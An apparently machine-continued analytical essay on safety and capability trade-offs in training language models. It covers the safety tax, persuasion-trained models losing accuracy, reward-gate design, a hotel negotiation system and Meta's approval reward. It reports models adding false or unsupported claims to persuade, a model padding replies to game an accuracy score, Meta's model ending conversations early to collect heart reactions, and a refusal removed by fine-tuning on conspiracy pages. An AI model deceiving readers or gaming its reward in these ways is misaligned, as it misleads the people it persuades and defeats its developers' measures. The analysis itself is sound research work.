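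Safety training can also weaken a model's reasoning, which researchers call the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as any drop in reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training:

$$\text{tax} = \max\bigl(0,\ J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $J_r$ measures reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training, and $\theta$ is the model afterwards. If safety training lowers a model's reasoning accuracy from 80 per cent to 76 per cent, the tax is 4 points.

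The evidence that safety training reduces reasoning accuracy comes from experiments that train a model first to reason and then to be safe. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that the reasoning stage made models less safe. The safety stage restored their safety but significantly lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on direct refusals restored more safety than training on SafeChain, another safety dataset, but it also lowered accuracy more. *Safety Tax* describes the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, though only for training in this order.

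Later work gives reason to doubt that the safety tax is fixed. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. It also cites a method that leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged. *SAVeR$^2$* is designed to avoid the tax altogether by selecting training examples of moderate difficulty and using rewards that a program can verify. If the size of the tax depends on the examples and on which parameters may change, much of it comes from the training method.

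The safety tax may not fall to zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the remedies it reviews reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. But the survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes the point in dispute. The definition in *SAVeR$^2$* is more useful because it allows the tax to be zero.

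Strong new models don't settle the question either. Claude Opus 5 was substantially more capable than Opus 4.8 and rarely refused harmless requests, but showing that safety training hadn't made it less capable or helpful would require testing the same model without that training.

### What remains by definition

Most of the original conflict was avoidable. There was never much conflict on ordinary requests, and better labels removed most of the evasiveness that models had learned from Anthropic's first dataset. Refusals of harmless requests that merely look dangerous have fallen as models and classifiers have improved, although most of the figures come from the developers themselves. The conflict remains when a user asks for help with a clearly harmful act. A developer can make the refusal kinder and more informative, but the user still doesn't get the help they asked for.

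Dual-use requests lie in between, and greater intelligence can't fully resolve them. A technician and a bomb-maker could type exactly the same question about a pyrogen. Even a model that understood the prompt perfectly couldn't tell which of them had sent it, so it would have to choose one reply for both. Suppose a full answer does one unit of good when the user is legitimate and 50 units of harm when the user is malicious. Answering is then worthwhile on average only if fewer than one in 51 of the people asking, or about 2 per cent, are malicious. Knowing more about who is asking can change that share in a way that better training can't.

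Anthropic now uses that kind of information. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. If vetting cut the malicious share in the example from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a full answer would go from net harmful to net beneficial with no change to the model. A hobbyist with the same legitimate question but no organisation behind them could still be denied a full answer.

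## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained to persuade?

Researchers who trained helpful and harmless models rewarded both qualities, but persuasion researchers have mostly rewarded persuasion alone, and only some have measured the effect on accuracy. The most detailed evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose study appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and later in *Science*. How much accuracy their models lost depended heavily on how the researchers made them more persuasive.

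### How the experiments worked

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three online experiments with adults in the UK. They report 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and 42,357 of the participants were unique. The experiments covered 707 political issues and 19 language models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced models of early 2025.

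Each participant rated three statements about one issue before and after talking with a model for two to ten turns. Participants didn't have to go past the second turn to be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions, such as to use facts and evidence, to tell stories, or to make arguments that fit the listener's moral values. The most basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Because the assignment was random, differences in persuasion between the groups are good evidence of the instructions' effects.

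To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim in 668,823 messages, which yielded 466,769. The automatic fact-checker gave them an average score of 77 out of 100 and rated 81 per cent as accurate.

Human professionals tested the fact-checker only on messages from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reported agreement is also a correlation, which would stay the same if the checker scored every claim ten points too high. The 81 per cent could therefore be somewhat too high or too low. Comparisons between models are safer, as long as the checker's scores are off by the same amount for each model.

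### What the persuasion reward model did

In the second experiment, the researchers tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. They applied both to the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which they had first trained for ordinary conversation.

The first method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The examples were 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

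The second was the persuasion reward model, which was trained on 56,283 conversations and selected the best of 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the third experiment). Its scores were not used to update the chat model's parameters, so it only made persuasive replies more likely to appear.

Some versions of Llama had neither method, some had one and some had both, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each.

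| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

Without either method, the models shifted opinion by 7.3 points, so the reward model made them about a third more persuasive. With the reward model, roughly one more claim in every 45 was inaccurate. This loss of accuracy was small, but the optimisation was also mild. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the persuasion gain a likely lower bound, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instruction and could not, for example, switch from stories to statistics.

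Oddly, supervised fine-tuning on the most persuasive conversations left the models about as persuasive as before but made them clearly more accurate. One possible reason is that some of the conversations came from GPT-4o, a more accurate model, and the Llama models may have picked up the habits that make it accurate along with its style. The experiment wasn't designed to test this.

The reward model increased persuasiveness less in commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. It had no detectable effect in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so choosing among them makes little difference.

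Accuracy fell much more between two releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version shifted opinion by 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI's changes between the two are not public, and nothing in the study indicates that the company rewarded persuasion, so the comparison can't show that training for persuasion caused the loss of accuracy.

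### When the prompt asks for facts

The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight. It shifted opinion by 10.60 points, 27 per cent more than the basic instruction's 8.34. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out the person's own views. Tailoring replies to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, added just 0.43 points on average.

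The same request for facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. The table shows the share of their claims that the checker rated accurate.

| Model | Other instructions | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), third experiment | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

GPT-4.5 scored 12 to 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, so comparisons along the rows are safer than comparisons down the columns. The declines of 10 to 16 points are still several times larger than the one from the persuasion reward model, and they required no training. The models were told to provide high-quality facts, but they responded with more claims of lower average quality. Whatever links persuasion to inaccuracy was therefore already present in these models before anyone rewarded them for persuading.

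### Why more claims can mean worse ones

The researchers' explanation starts with information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, density and persuasion had a correlation of 0.77, with a very wide 95 per cent interval of 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. When asked for facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

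Those figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate the extra claims were. Ten claims at 78 per cent accuracy include 7.8 accurate ones, and 25 claims at 62 per cent include 15.5. The 15 extra claims therefore added only 7.7 accurate ones, so about half of them were inaccurate. Accurate claims roughly doubled, while inaccurate ones rose from 2.2 to 9.5. The counts are bounds and the percentages are averages over conversations, so the true figures will differ somewhat. The estimate for the extra claims also assumes that the first ten stayed as accurate as before, but the instruction may have made every claim a little less reliable.

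The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, offers a possible reason in its summary of the results, *How do AI models persuade?* Models that keep adding information may eventually run out of facts they know reliably and turn to weaker material. AISI also cautions that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones.

Two further results support that caution. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than with the ordinary request for facts. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The reported p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −1.7 to +0.3 points, so the fabrications are unlikely to have helped much. This is still a weak test of deliberate lying, because the instruction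 added so few false claims.

The second result comes from a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of related quantities. The researchers used the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones to predict how far opinion moved in each condition. Once they accounted for the total, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three experiments.

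If false claims are only a by-product, a model that made just as many claims but kept them accurate should persuade about as well. The conflict between persuasion and accuracy would then come from a limit on what the model knows or checks, much like the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that arose when chat models were too weak to tell a risky request from a harmless one. That would be good news for developers, because such limits can change.

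The number of claims can't fully explain the gain, though. The persuasion reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 points of persuasion, or 15 per cent of the 2.32-point gain. The rate of 0.30 comes from comparing instructions and may not carry over exactly, but the gap is large. The reward model must have selected for something else, perhaps better-chosen claims or more convincing wording. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion that their methods produced across all conditions, and 75 per cent among the commercial models.

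The idea that models run out of facts also fits some models better than others. Among the models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more accurate, as one would expect if they had learned more facts. But more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years earlier and is unlikely to have learned more facts than GPT-4.5. A developer's training may also affect how readily a model makes claims when it is uncertain.

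The researchers then estimated the effect of using every available method at once. They built a statistical model to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, then looked at the actual results of the top 500. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, while the average condition had 5.6 claims and 16 per cent. A participant therefore encountered between six and seven inaccurate claims in one of the most persuasive conversations and about one in an average conversation.

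### Training on a simulated audience

Selecting among replies doesn't change the chat model, so it can't show the effects of training the model itself to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to win over an audience. They use the title to mean competitive success that reduces a model's alignment.

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated audience members, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the message they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what the audience members thought of the messages.

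The audience was artificial, and some of its members were fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou summarise their results in pairs of numbers, such as a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation. Their detailed results show that this gain came from Llama, while the rise in disinformation came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points with the same training method. The next table pairs each gain with the same model's deception rate, using the version of the training that included the audience's thoughts. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained self exceeded 50 per cent. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, for misrepresentation in sales and for disinformation in the other two tasks.

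| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

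Deception rose in five of the six rows, but from a low level. The 39.6 per cent increase in misrepresentation in the first row means about 13 flagged pitches instead of nine, in a test of 1,024 products. The largest relative increase, 188.6 per cent for Qwen on social media, means about 49 flagged posts instead of 17. The exception was Llama on social media, where its posts won more likes and contained less disinformation than before.

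"Disinformation" also has an unusual meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any message with a number or quantitative claim that was not in the source text. For example, one trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. That is an error, but a correct figure the model remembered from elsewhere would also count as disinformation, and a false statement without numbers would not. The measure partly captures how many statistics a model adds, so it is closer to information density than to accuracy as Hackenburg and colleagues define it. The rise in the elections task might reflect the same tendency to include more claims.

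The sales measure is closer to ordinary deception, since it tests whether a pitch would count as an unfair or deceptive practice. In one example, the trained model added that a watch case was made of soft silicone, a detail missing from the product description. All the models had instructions to stay faithful to the source, so adding such a detail broke that instruction as well as risking an error.

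When the researchers repeated the experiments with a different simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the link with disinformation weakened. The trained models still gained 4 to 7 points in the elections task, but the average change in disinformation was zero. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18 per cent. So the same kind of training can win votes with or without adding unsupported numbers, depending on what the audience responds to.

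Only the sales result has any support from real people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's description in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices, very close to its success rate with the simulated shoppers. The reported significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging the same 49 pairs, so the result is less certain than it looks. The participants also didn't buy anything and couldn't compare the descriptions with the real products.

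### Separating the stages of training

A newer experiment again used human readers and trained the model in several stages. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other developers had altered to refuse less often. It still refused requests to make a text more persuasive, so the researchers overcame this by training it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories. They then trained it on persuasive arguments.

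The last stage of training used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's minds more than the other. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) trained the model on these pairs without a separate reward model. IPO raises the probability of the more persuasive argument relative to the less persuasive one until the gap reaches a set target, which is meant to limit over-optimisation.

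The 835 participants, all in the United States, read short texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. On the study's scale, the average shift was 0.103 for the conspiracy-trained model, 0.178 after training on persuasive arguments and 0.185 after IPO. The increase after training on persuasive arguments was 0.30 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, and the further increase after IPO could easily be chance.

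This result may differ from that of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found no significant gain from supervised fine-tuning, because their untrained models already had instructions to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues trained the conspiracy stage with an instruction to give a truthful opinion and the next stage with an instruction to be more persuasive. If they kept those instructions when generating the texts, some of the gain may come from the instruction to persuade rather than from the training. IPO also reused the arguments from the stage before it, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

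It is harder to explain why personalised texts that GPT-4 wrote to persuade had no more effect than neutral ones, when a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points in the UK experiments. The difference could lie in the topics, the texts or the participants. It is a reason not to read too much into the GPT-4 experiment alone, especially as the researchers did not preregister it.

Dalmiere and colleagues show that a small model can become more persuasive with modest computing power. They did not measure accuracy, although someone should check the claims of a model trained on conspiracy pages. Without that measurement, we can't tell how accuracy changed alongside the two gains in persuasiveness.

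### Points without a frontier

None of these runs included a reward for accuracy, so nothing in the training counteracted the fall in accuracy when it occurred. The persuasion reward model scored expected changes in belief, the simulated audiences chose the message they liked better, and IPO favoured arguments that had persuaded more people.

The results therefore show individual combinations of persuasion and accuracy, some of which probably lie well inside the Pareto frontier. In the Llama experiment, the reward model and supervised fine-tuning did not interact significantly in their effects on persuasion. If their effects on accuracy also add up, a model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive than one with neither, and its share of accurate claims would be about 2.7 points higher. A developer could then have improved both persuasion and accuracy without rewarding accuracy.

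Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate among those that Hackenburg and colleagues trained identically for conversation. Persuasion rose by 1.83 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. Greater size improves the best combination of persuasion and accuracy a model can reach, while the right mix of training methods brings a model of a given size closer to that limit.

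Finding the frontier between persuasion and accuracy would take a series of training runs that differ only in the weight the reward gives to accuracy. If accuracy rose over several increases in that weight before persuasion began to fall, most of the accuracy losses measured so far would be avoidable. If persuasion fell from the first increase, the two goals would conflict more than the evidence on false claims suggests.

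## What would each method do with a persuasive reply that is partly false?

Until someone runs that series of experiments, an invented example can show which replies each method would reward. Suppose a campaigner asks a model to argue for a new railway line, and the model can write any of four replies. Persuasion is how many points a reply shifts opinion, and accuracy is the share of its claims that are true.

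| Reply | Claims | False claims | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| C | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| D | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0.60 |

Each reply in the table is more persuasive and less accurate than the one above it, so no reply beats another on both goals. Each also contains more claims, as the most persuasive conversations did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The example assumes that the developer can measure both scores perfectly.

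### What a weight decides

A weighted sum gives each reply the reward

$$R = P + wQ,$$

where $P$ is persuasion, $Q$ is accuracy and $w$ is the weight. Reply C is 0.20 more accurate than D but one point less persuasive, so it scores higher once $0.20w$ is more than 1, which happens when $w$ is above 5. The same calculation puts B ahead of C above 13.3 and A ahead of B above 40.

| Weight on accuracy | Winning reply |
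|---|---|
| Below 5 | D |
| 5 to 13.3 | C |
| 13.3 to 40 | B |
| Above 40 | A |

A developer who accepts one false claim in 20 but not one in five needs a weight between 13.3 and 40. A weight of 20 means only that 5 percentage points of accuracy are worth one point of persuasion, so the developer has to train a model to find out which replies it favours.

The right weight also depends on the audience. On a topic where people are twice as easy to persuade, the four persuasion scores become 2, 6, 10 and 12, and all the boundaries double. A weight of 20 then selects C instead of B. A model with a fixed weight would therefore make more false claims on the topics where people are easiest to persuade.

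### A gate that rewards failure

Llama 2's gate used the safety score as the reward if the prompt had a risk tag or the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. A developer could replace safety with accuracy and helpfulness with persuasion.

If the developer tagged every persuasion prompt as risky, accuracy would be the only reward. Reply A would win, but so would any other reply without a false claim, including one that made no attempt to persuade. The model would therefore learn to state facts cautiously instead of persuading.

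Without the tags, a reply's score depends on whether its accuracy meets the threshold. Suppose the developer wants at least 85 per cent of claims to be true, and divides persuasion by 10 so that both scores lie between 0 and 1. Replies A and B pass and earn their persuasion scores, while C and D fail and earn their accuracy scores.

| Reply | Passes? | Reward under a copy of Llama 2's rule | Reward under a repaired rule |
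|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | No | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| D | No | 0.60 | −0.40 |

Under the copied rule, C scores highest although it fails the test, and even D scores higher than both replies that pass. Llama 2 later applies a logit and whitening to the reward, but these would not help because they keep the scores in the same order.

The original rule has the same fault, but its low threshold keeps it small. A failing reply's reward is its safety score, which is always below the threshold. Llama 2's threshold was 0.15, so a failing reply could outscore a passing one only if the passing reply's helpfulness was also below 0.15. With a threshold of 0.85, a failing reply can score almost 0.85, and a passing reply would have to shift opinion by 8.5 points to be sure of beating it.

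Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would not work here, because a reply in which 85 per cent of the claims are false would pass. All four replies in the example would also pass, and D would win. A safety score of 0.15 means that a classifier rates the reply as very likely to be unsafe, whereas an accuracy of 0.15 is the proportion of claims that are true, and an acceptable proportion has to be high.

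A better repair is to subtract 1 from the accuracy score of any reply that fails. Failing replies then always get a negative reward, and B wins with 0.30. Reply C still scores higher than D, so a model that writes mostly failing replies can improve step by step. (The developer would have to drop the logit, which can't take negative numbers. A passing reply that pushed people away from the campaigner's position could also still score below a failing one.)

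A model can still pass the repaired rule by padding its reply with true claims. If it adds nine trivial ones to reply C, such as the name of the capital, 29 of the reply's 34 claims are true and its accuracy rises to 0.853, even though the five false claims remain. If the padding doesn't make the reply less persuasive, the reply now scores 0.50 and beats B. A weighted sum or a constraint would also reward padding, since all three methods measure accuracy as the share of claims that are true. Counting false claims instead would prevent this but would favour short replies.

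### A limit on average accuracy

Safe RLHF would let the developer state the requirement directly. Suppose average accuracy must be at least 0.90. If the model always wrote the same reply, the best choice would be B, with a persuasion of 3. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can write different replies on different occasions. Writing B two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time gives

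$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.80) = 0.90 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{2}{3}(3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(5) = 3.67.$$

No other mixture does better. Mixing B with D, for instance, reaches only 3.43 at the same accuracy.

The Lagrange multiplier for this limit is 13.3, the weight at which B and C tie. Moving from B to C raises persuasion by 2 points and lowers accuracy by 0.15, or 13.3 points of persuasion per unit of accuracy. Relaxing the limit from 0.90 to 0.89 would therefore raise average persuasion by about 0.13 points.

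Under this policy, one reader in three gets a reply in which a fifth of the claims are false. It is the same safety compensation that Peng and colleagues found in Safe RLHF, where very safe replies made up for unsafe ones. Their remedy carries over easily. The penalty would apply only to the amount by which a reply falls short of 0.90, so B's extra accuracy couldn't offset C's false claims:

$$R = P - \lambda \max(0.90 - Q,\ 0).$$

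Reply B then wins for any penalty weight $\lambda$ above 20. With the plain weighted sum, A wins if the weight is too large, because every improvement in accuracy earns more reward. Compared with the mixed policy, the developer gives up two-thirds of a point of average persuasion, but no reader gets C.

### Why a fixed weight can reach the same frontier

The boundary for the fixed weight and the multiplier for the constraint are both 13.3. Under ideal conditions, the two methods can reach exactly the same trade-offs.

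If a model can mix replies, its average results can lie anywhere on the line between two of them. The best attainable results therefore follow a line from D to C to B to A. Each added unit of accuracy reduces persuasion by 5 points from D to C, 13.3 from C to B, and 40 from B to A. Because the reduction grows at each step, every corner of the line is the best choice for some range of weights, and every point between two corners ties for best at one weight. Whatever limit the developer sets on accuracy, some fixed weight makes the same policy optimal.

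Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. A duality gap is the difference between the best result under a constraint and the value found by choosing the best penalty weight. In the example, the penalised value for a given weight $w$ is the highest value of $P + w(Q - 0.90)$ among the four replies. Its minimum is 3.67, at a weight of 13.3. The mixed policy achieves the same value, so the gap is zero. If the model had to give the same reply every time, the best result would be 3 and the gap would be 0.67.

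Paternain and colleagues' proof depends on the same kind of mixing. For any two policies, a third can achieve any point between their average rewards, so the best attainable reward is a concave function of the limits. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets every limit with some margin, as always writing A does in the example. Strictly, it applies only to policies that can take any form, but they also show that the gap stays small if a neural network can closely imitate any such policy. They conclude that varying the weights and varying the limits trace the same Pareto frontier.

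The equivalence holds for averages but fails if each reply has to meet the limit on its own. Suppose the model could also write a reply E with a persuasion of 4 and an accuracy of 0.87. If every reply needed an accuracy of at least 0.86, E would be the best choice. But no fixed weight would make E the best choice, because it beats B only when the weight is below 12.5 and beats C only when the weight is above 14.3.

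At a weight of exactly 13.3, B and C tie at 15.67, so always writing C scores as well as the two-to-one mixture, although it breaks the limit. The right weight makes the right policy optimal, but training may still settle on another policy with the same score. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place. No fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that the agent learns to do so.

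They solve this by giving the policy the current multiplier as an input and updating the multiplier while the system is in use. In the railway example, each C falls 0.10 short of the limit and pushes the multiplier up, while each B exceeds the limit by 0.05 and pushes the multiplier down by half as much. Two Bs cancel one C, so the model settles into the correct mixture. For a real persuasion model, this would require checking the accuracy of its replies throughout deployment.

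The KL penalty, which keeps a trained model close to its starting point, removes the tie. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that with this penalty each weight has a single best policy, which Lambert's formula gives with $P + wQ$ as the score. If the starting model is equally likely to write each of the four replies and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, a weight of about 16.5 on accuracy brings average accuracy to 0.90. The model then writes A 15 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent, C 31 per cent and D 3 per cent, for an average persuasion of 3.41. The KL penalty lowers persuasion a little, and the probability of the least accurate reply never reaches zero.

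Huang and colleagues apply this by scoring replies that the starting model has already written and using the scores to calculate the weight that will meet the limit. They then train the model once with that weight fixed. They describe the alternative, adjusting the multiplier throughout training, as requiring a lot of computation and often unstable. In one illustration, they used 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, with safety scores from Safe RLHF's cost model.

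### Where Safe RLHF's advantage could come from

Dai and colleagues reported that their moving penalty beat all seven fixed weights they tried. If a well-chosen fixed weight can in theory do as well, something other than the form of the reward must explain the result.

The choice of weights is an obvious possible explanation. Applied to the four railway replies, the seven weights tested in Safe RLHF would select D at 0.01, 0.5, 1 and 2, a tie between C and D at 5, C at 10, and A at 100. None would select B, although B wins over a wide range of weights. This shows how easily a short list can miss the best weight, but not that the researchers missed it, because the scores in Safe RLHF have a different scale. A moving penalty searches for the weight during a single run, which is a practical advantage even if a fixed weight could reach the same result.

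Training is also far from ideal. A model that faces a heavy penalty from the first step may learn to refuse before it has learned to write a safe and useful answer, and then rarely produce the replies it would need to learn from. A moving penalty can start low, rise later and fall again. Dai and colleagues say that once the model meets the limit, a smaller multiplier avoids over-optimising for harmlessness, whereas a fixed weight keeps rewarding lower cost scores to the end of training. The theorem assumes that the scores are the true goals, so it does not account for any benefit from limiting how far a model optimises a flawed score.

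The evaluation method could also matter. The equivalence holds for average reward and average cost, but GPT-4 evaluated the finished models by comparing their replies with Alpaca-7B's. Two models with the same average scores can win different shares of these comparisons.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train a new model with its penalty weight fixed at the final multiplier from a Safe RLHF run, then compare the two models. If they did equally well, the advantage would have come from finding the right weight. If the model trained with the changing penalty still did better, how the weight changed during training would matter too. For persuasion, it matters most in practice which approach needs fewer runs, because measuring persuasion with real people is expensive.

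### A hotel negotiator with guardrails

Some developers already combine a reward for effective persuasion with penalties for undesirable claims. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL in July 2026) describes a system at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel business, that contacts hotel managers and tries to persuade them to lower their room prices. The paper's method, Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), is unrelated to the RePO method that Peng and colleagues built on Safe RLHF.

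REPO has three sources of reward. A reward model learns from 6,632 annotated examples which replies sound like those of a skilled negotiator. A language model acts as a judge and deducts points for listed faults. Simple programmed rules catch problems such as mixed languages or internal jargon. The judge and rule scores add up to a number $E$, limited to between −100 and 100, which scales the reward model's score:

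$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{model}}\left(1 \pm \frac{E}{100}\right).$$

The sign is plus when the reward model's score is positive and minus when it is negative, so a deduction always lowers the total. A deduction of 20 points lowers a score of 2 to 1.6 and a score of −2 to −2.4.

The deductions show what the company worried about. The judge takes off 5 points for ignoring an annoyed manager, 20 for agreeing to too high a price or offering services outside the job, including promises to call back, and 30 for treating silence as consent. The negotiating model's instructions forbid guarantees, promises of direct gains and invented prices.

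These guardrails are softer than a limit. If the reward model scores a reply at 3, a 20-point deduction lowers its reward to 2.4, which is still higher than the reward for a faultless reply scored at 2. A reply with a positive score can't end up with a negative reward, however many faults the judge finds.

Which of the railway replies wins depends on the size of the deductions. If one point were deducted for each percentage point of false claims, the formula would multiply persuasion by accuracy, and reply C would win with 4.0, ahead of D with 3.6 and B with 2.85. C would also win under OpenAI's reward for safe-completions, which is also a product, if accuracy replaced its safety score. For B to win under REPO, the deduction would have to be about 2.4 points for each percentage point of false claims.

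REPO's published judge prompt has no deduction for false claims about the market. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model told the manager of an e-sports hotel that several nearby e-sports hotels had already lowered their prices. The published instructions gave the model only the room's target and current prices. The claim might have been true, but nothing in the printed conversation supported it. Zeng and colleagues present the reply as better than the human-written one because it fits the hotel and mentions competitors. Such vague claims are persuasive, and a rule against inventing a neighbour's exact price doesn't cover them.

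The system worked as a negotiator. Three human experts gave it an average of 4.63 out of 5 on 30 real conversations. A model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, averaged 4.30, and the model before training averaged 3.43. REPO fixed 93 per cent of 45 conversations chosen because an earlier model had made mistakes in them, the same share as two simpler training methods. But it fixed 76 per cent of the 45 without leaving any problem behind, compared with 40 per cent for the better of those two methods.

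Fliggy then compared REPO with its existing dialogue system in 9,653 real conversations. Hotels agreed to 25.3 per cent of the changes REPO requested, about the same rate as for the company's human negotiators, compared with 19.3 per cent for the existing system. That system recognised intents instead of generating free replies, and none of the other trained models met the requirements for launch. The test therefore shows that the whole system was an improvement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the combined reward. The results also don't include a rate of false claims, which would be needed to plot REPO on a graph of persuasion against accuracy.

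### Approval as one reward among three

Meta has tested a weighted combination on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* adds a third reward model to those for helpfulness and safety. The new model predicts whether a user will respond to a reply with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. This measures approval rather than persuasion, but both are effects on a reader that don't require the reply to be true.

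Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, varying only the weight on Love reactions. Users then talked to one of the three at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies | False refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
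|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Research on persuasion and accuracy lacks a series like this, although three points make a very rough frontier. As the weight on approval rose, approval increased and helpfulness fell. Safety got slightly worse at the first step and then stayed level. Only about one in 1,000 replies gets a love reaction, so the estimates are uncertain. The 9.7 per cent increase has a 95 per cent interval from below 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent.

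The most heavily rewarded model also learned to end conversations before the user had finished, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. When one user typed gibberish several times, the model said goodbye each time.

The weights work somewhat differently here than in the railway example, because each reward model had its own set of prompts and scored only the replies to those. The weights therefore set the balance between three kinds of training, and no reply was scored for both approval and safety. In that respect the method resembles Llama 2's risk tags. A developer who used it to train accuracy on quiz questions and persuasion on political ones would be relying on the accuracy training to carry over to the political questions.

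Rewarding approval would have done little to improve accuracy. Meta's researchers found that their Love model was poor at telling factual from non-factual replies, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They suggest stopping the goodbyes by rewarding Love reactions only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. That would replace the weighted sum with something close to the repaired gate.

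### The nearest thing to joint training

No published study appears to have trained a model to be both persuasive and factually accurate and measured the trade-off between the two. Most recent work on training models to persuade leaves accuracy out of the reward. For example, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on changes in a simulated listener's beliefs at each turn.

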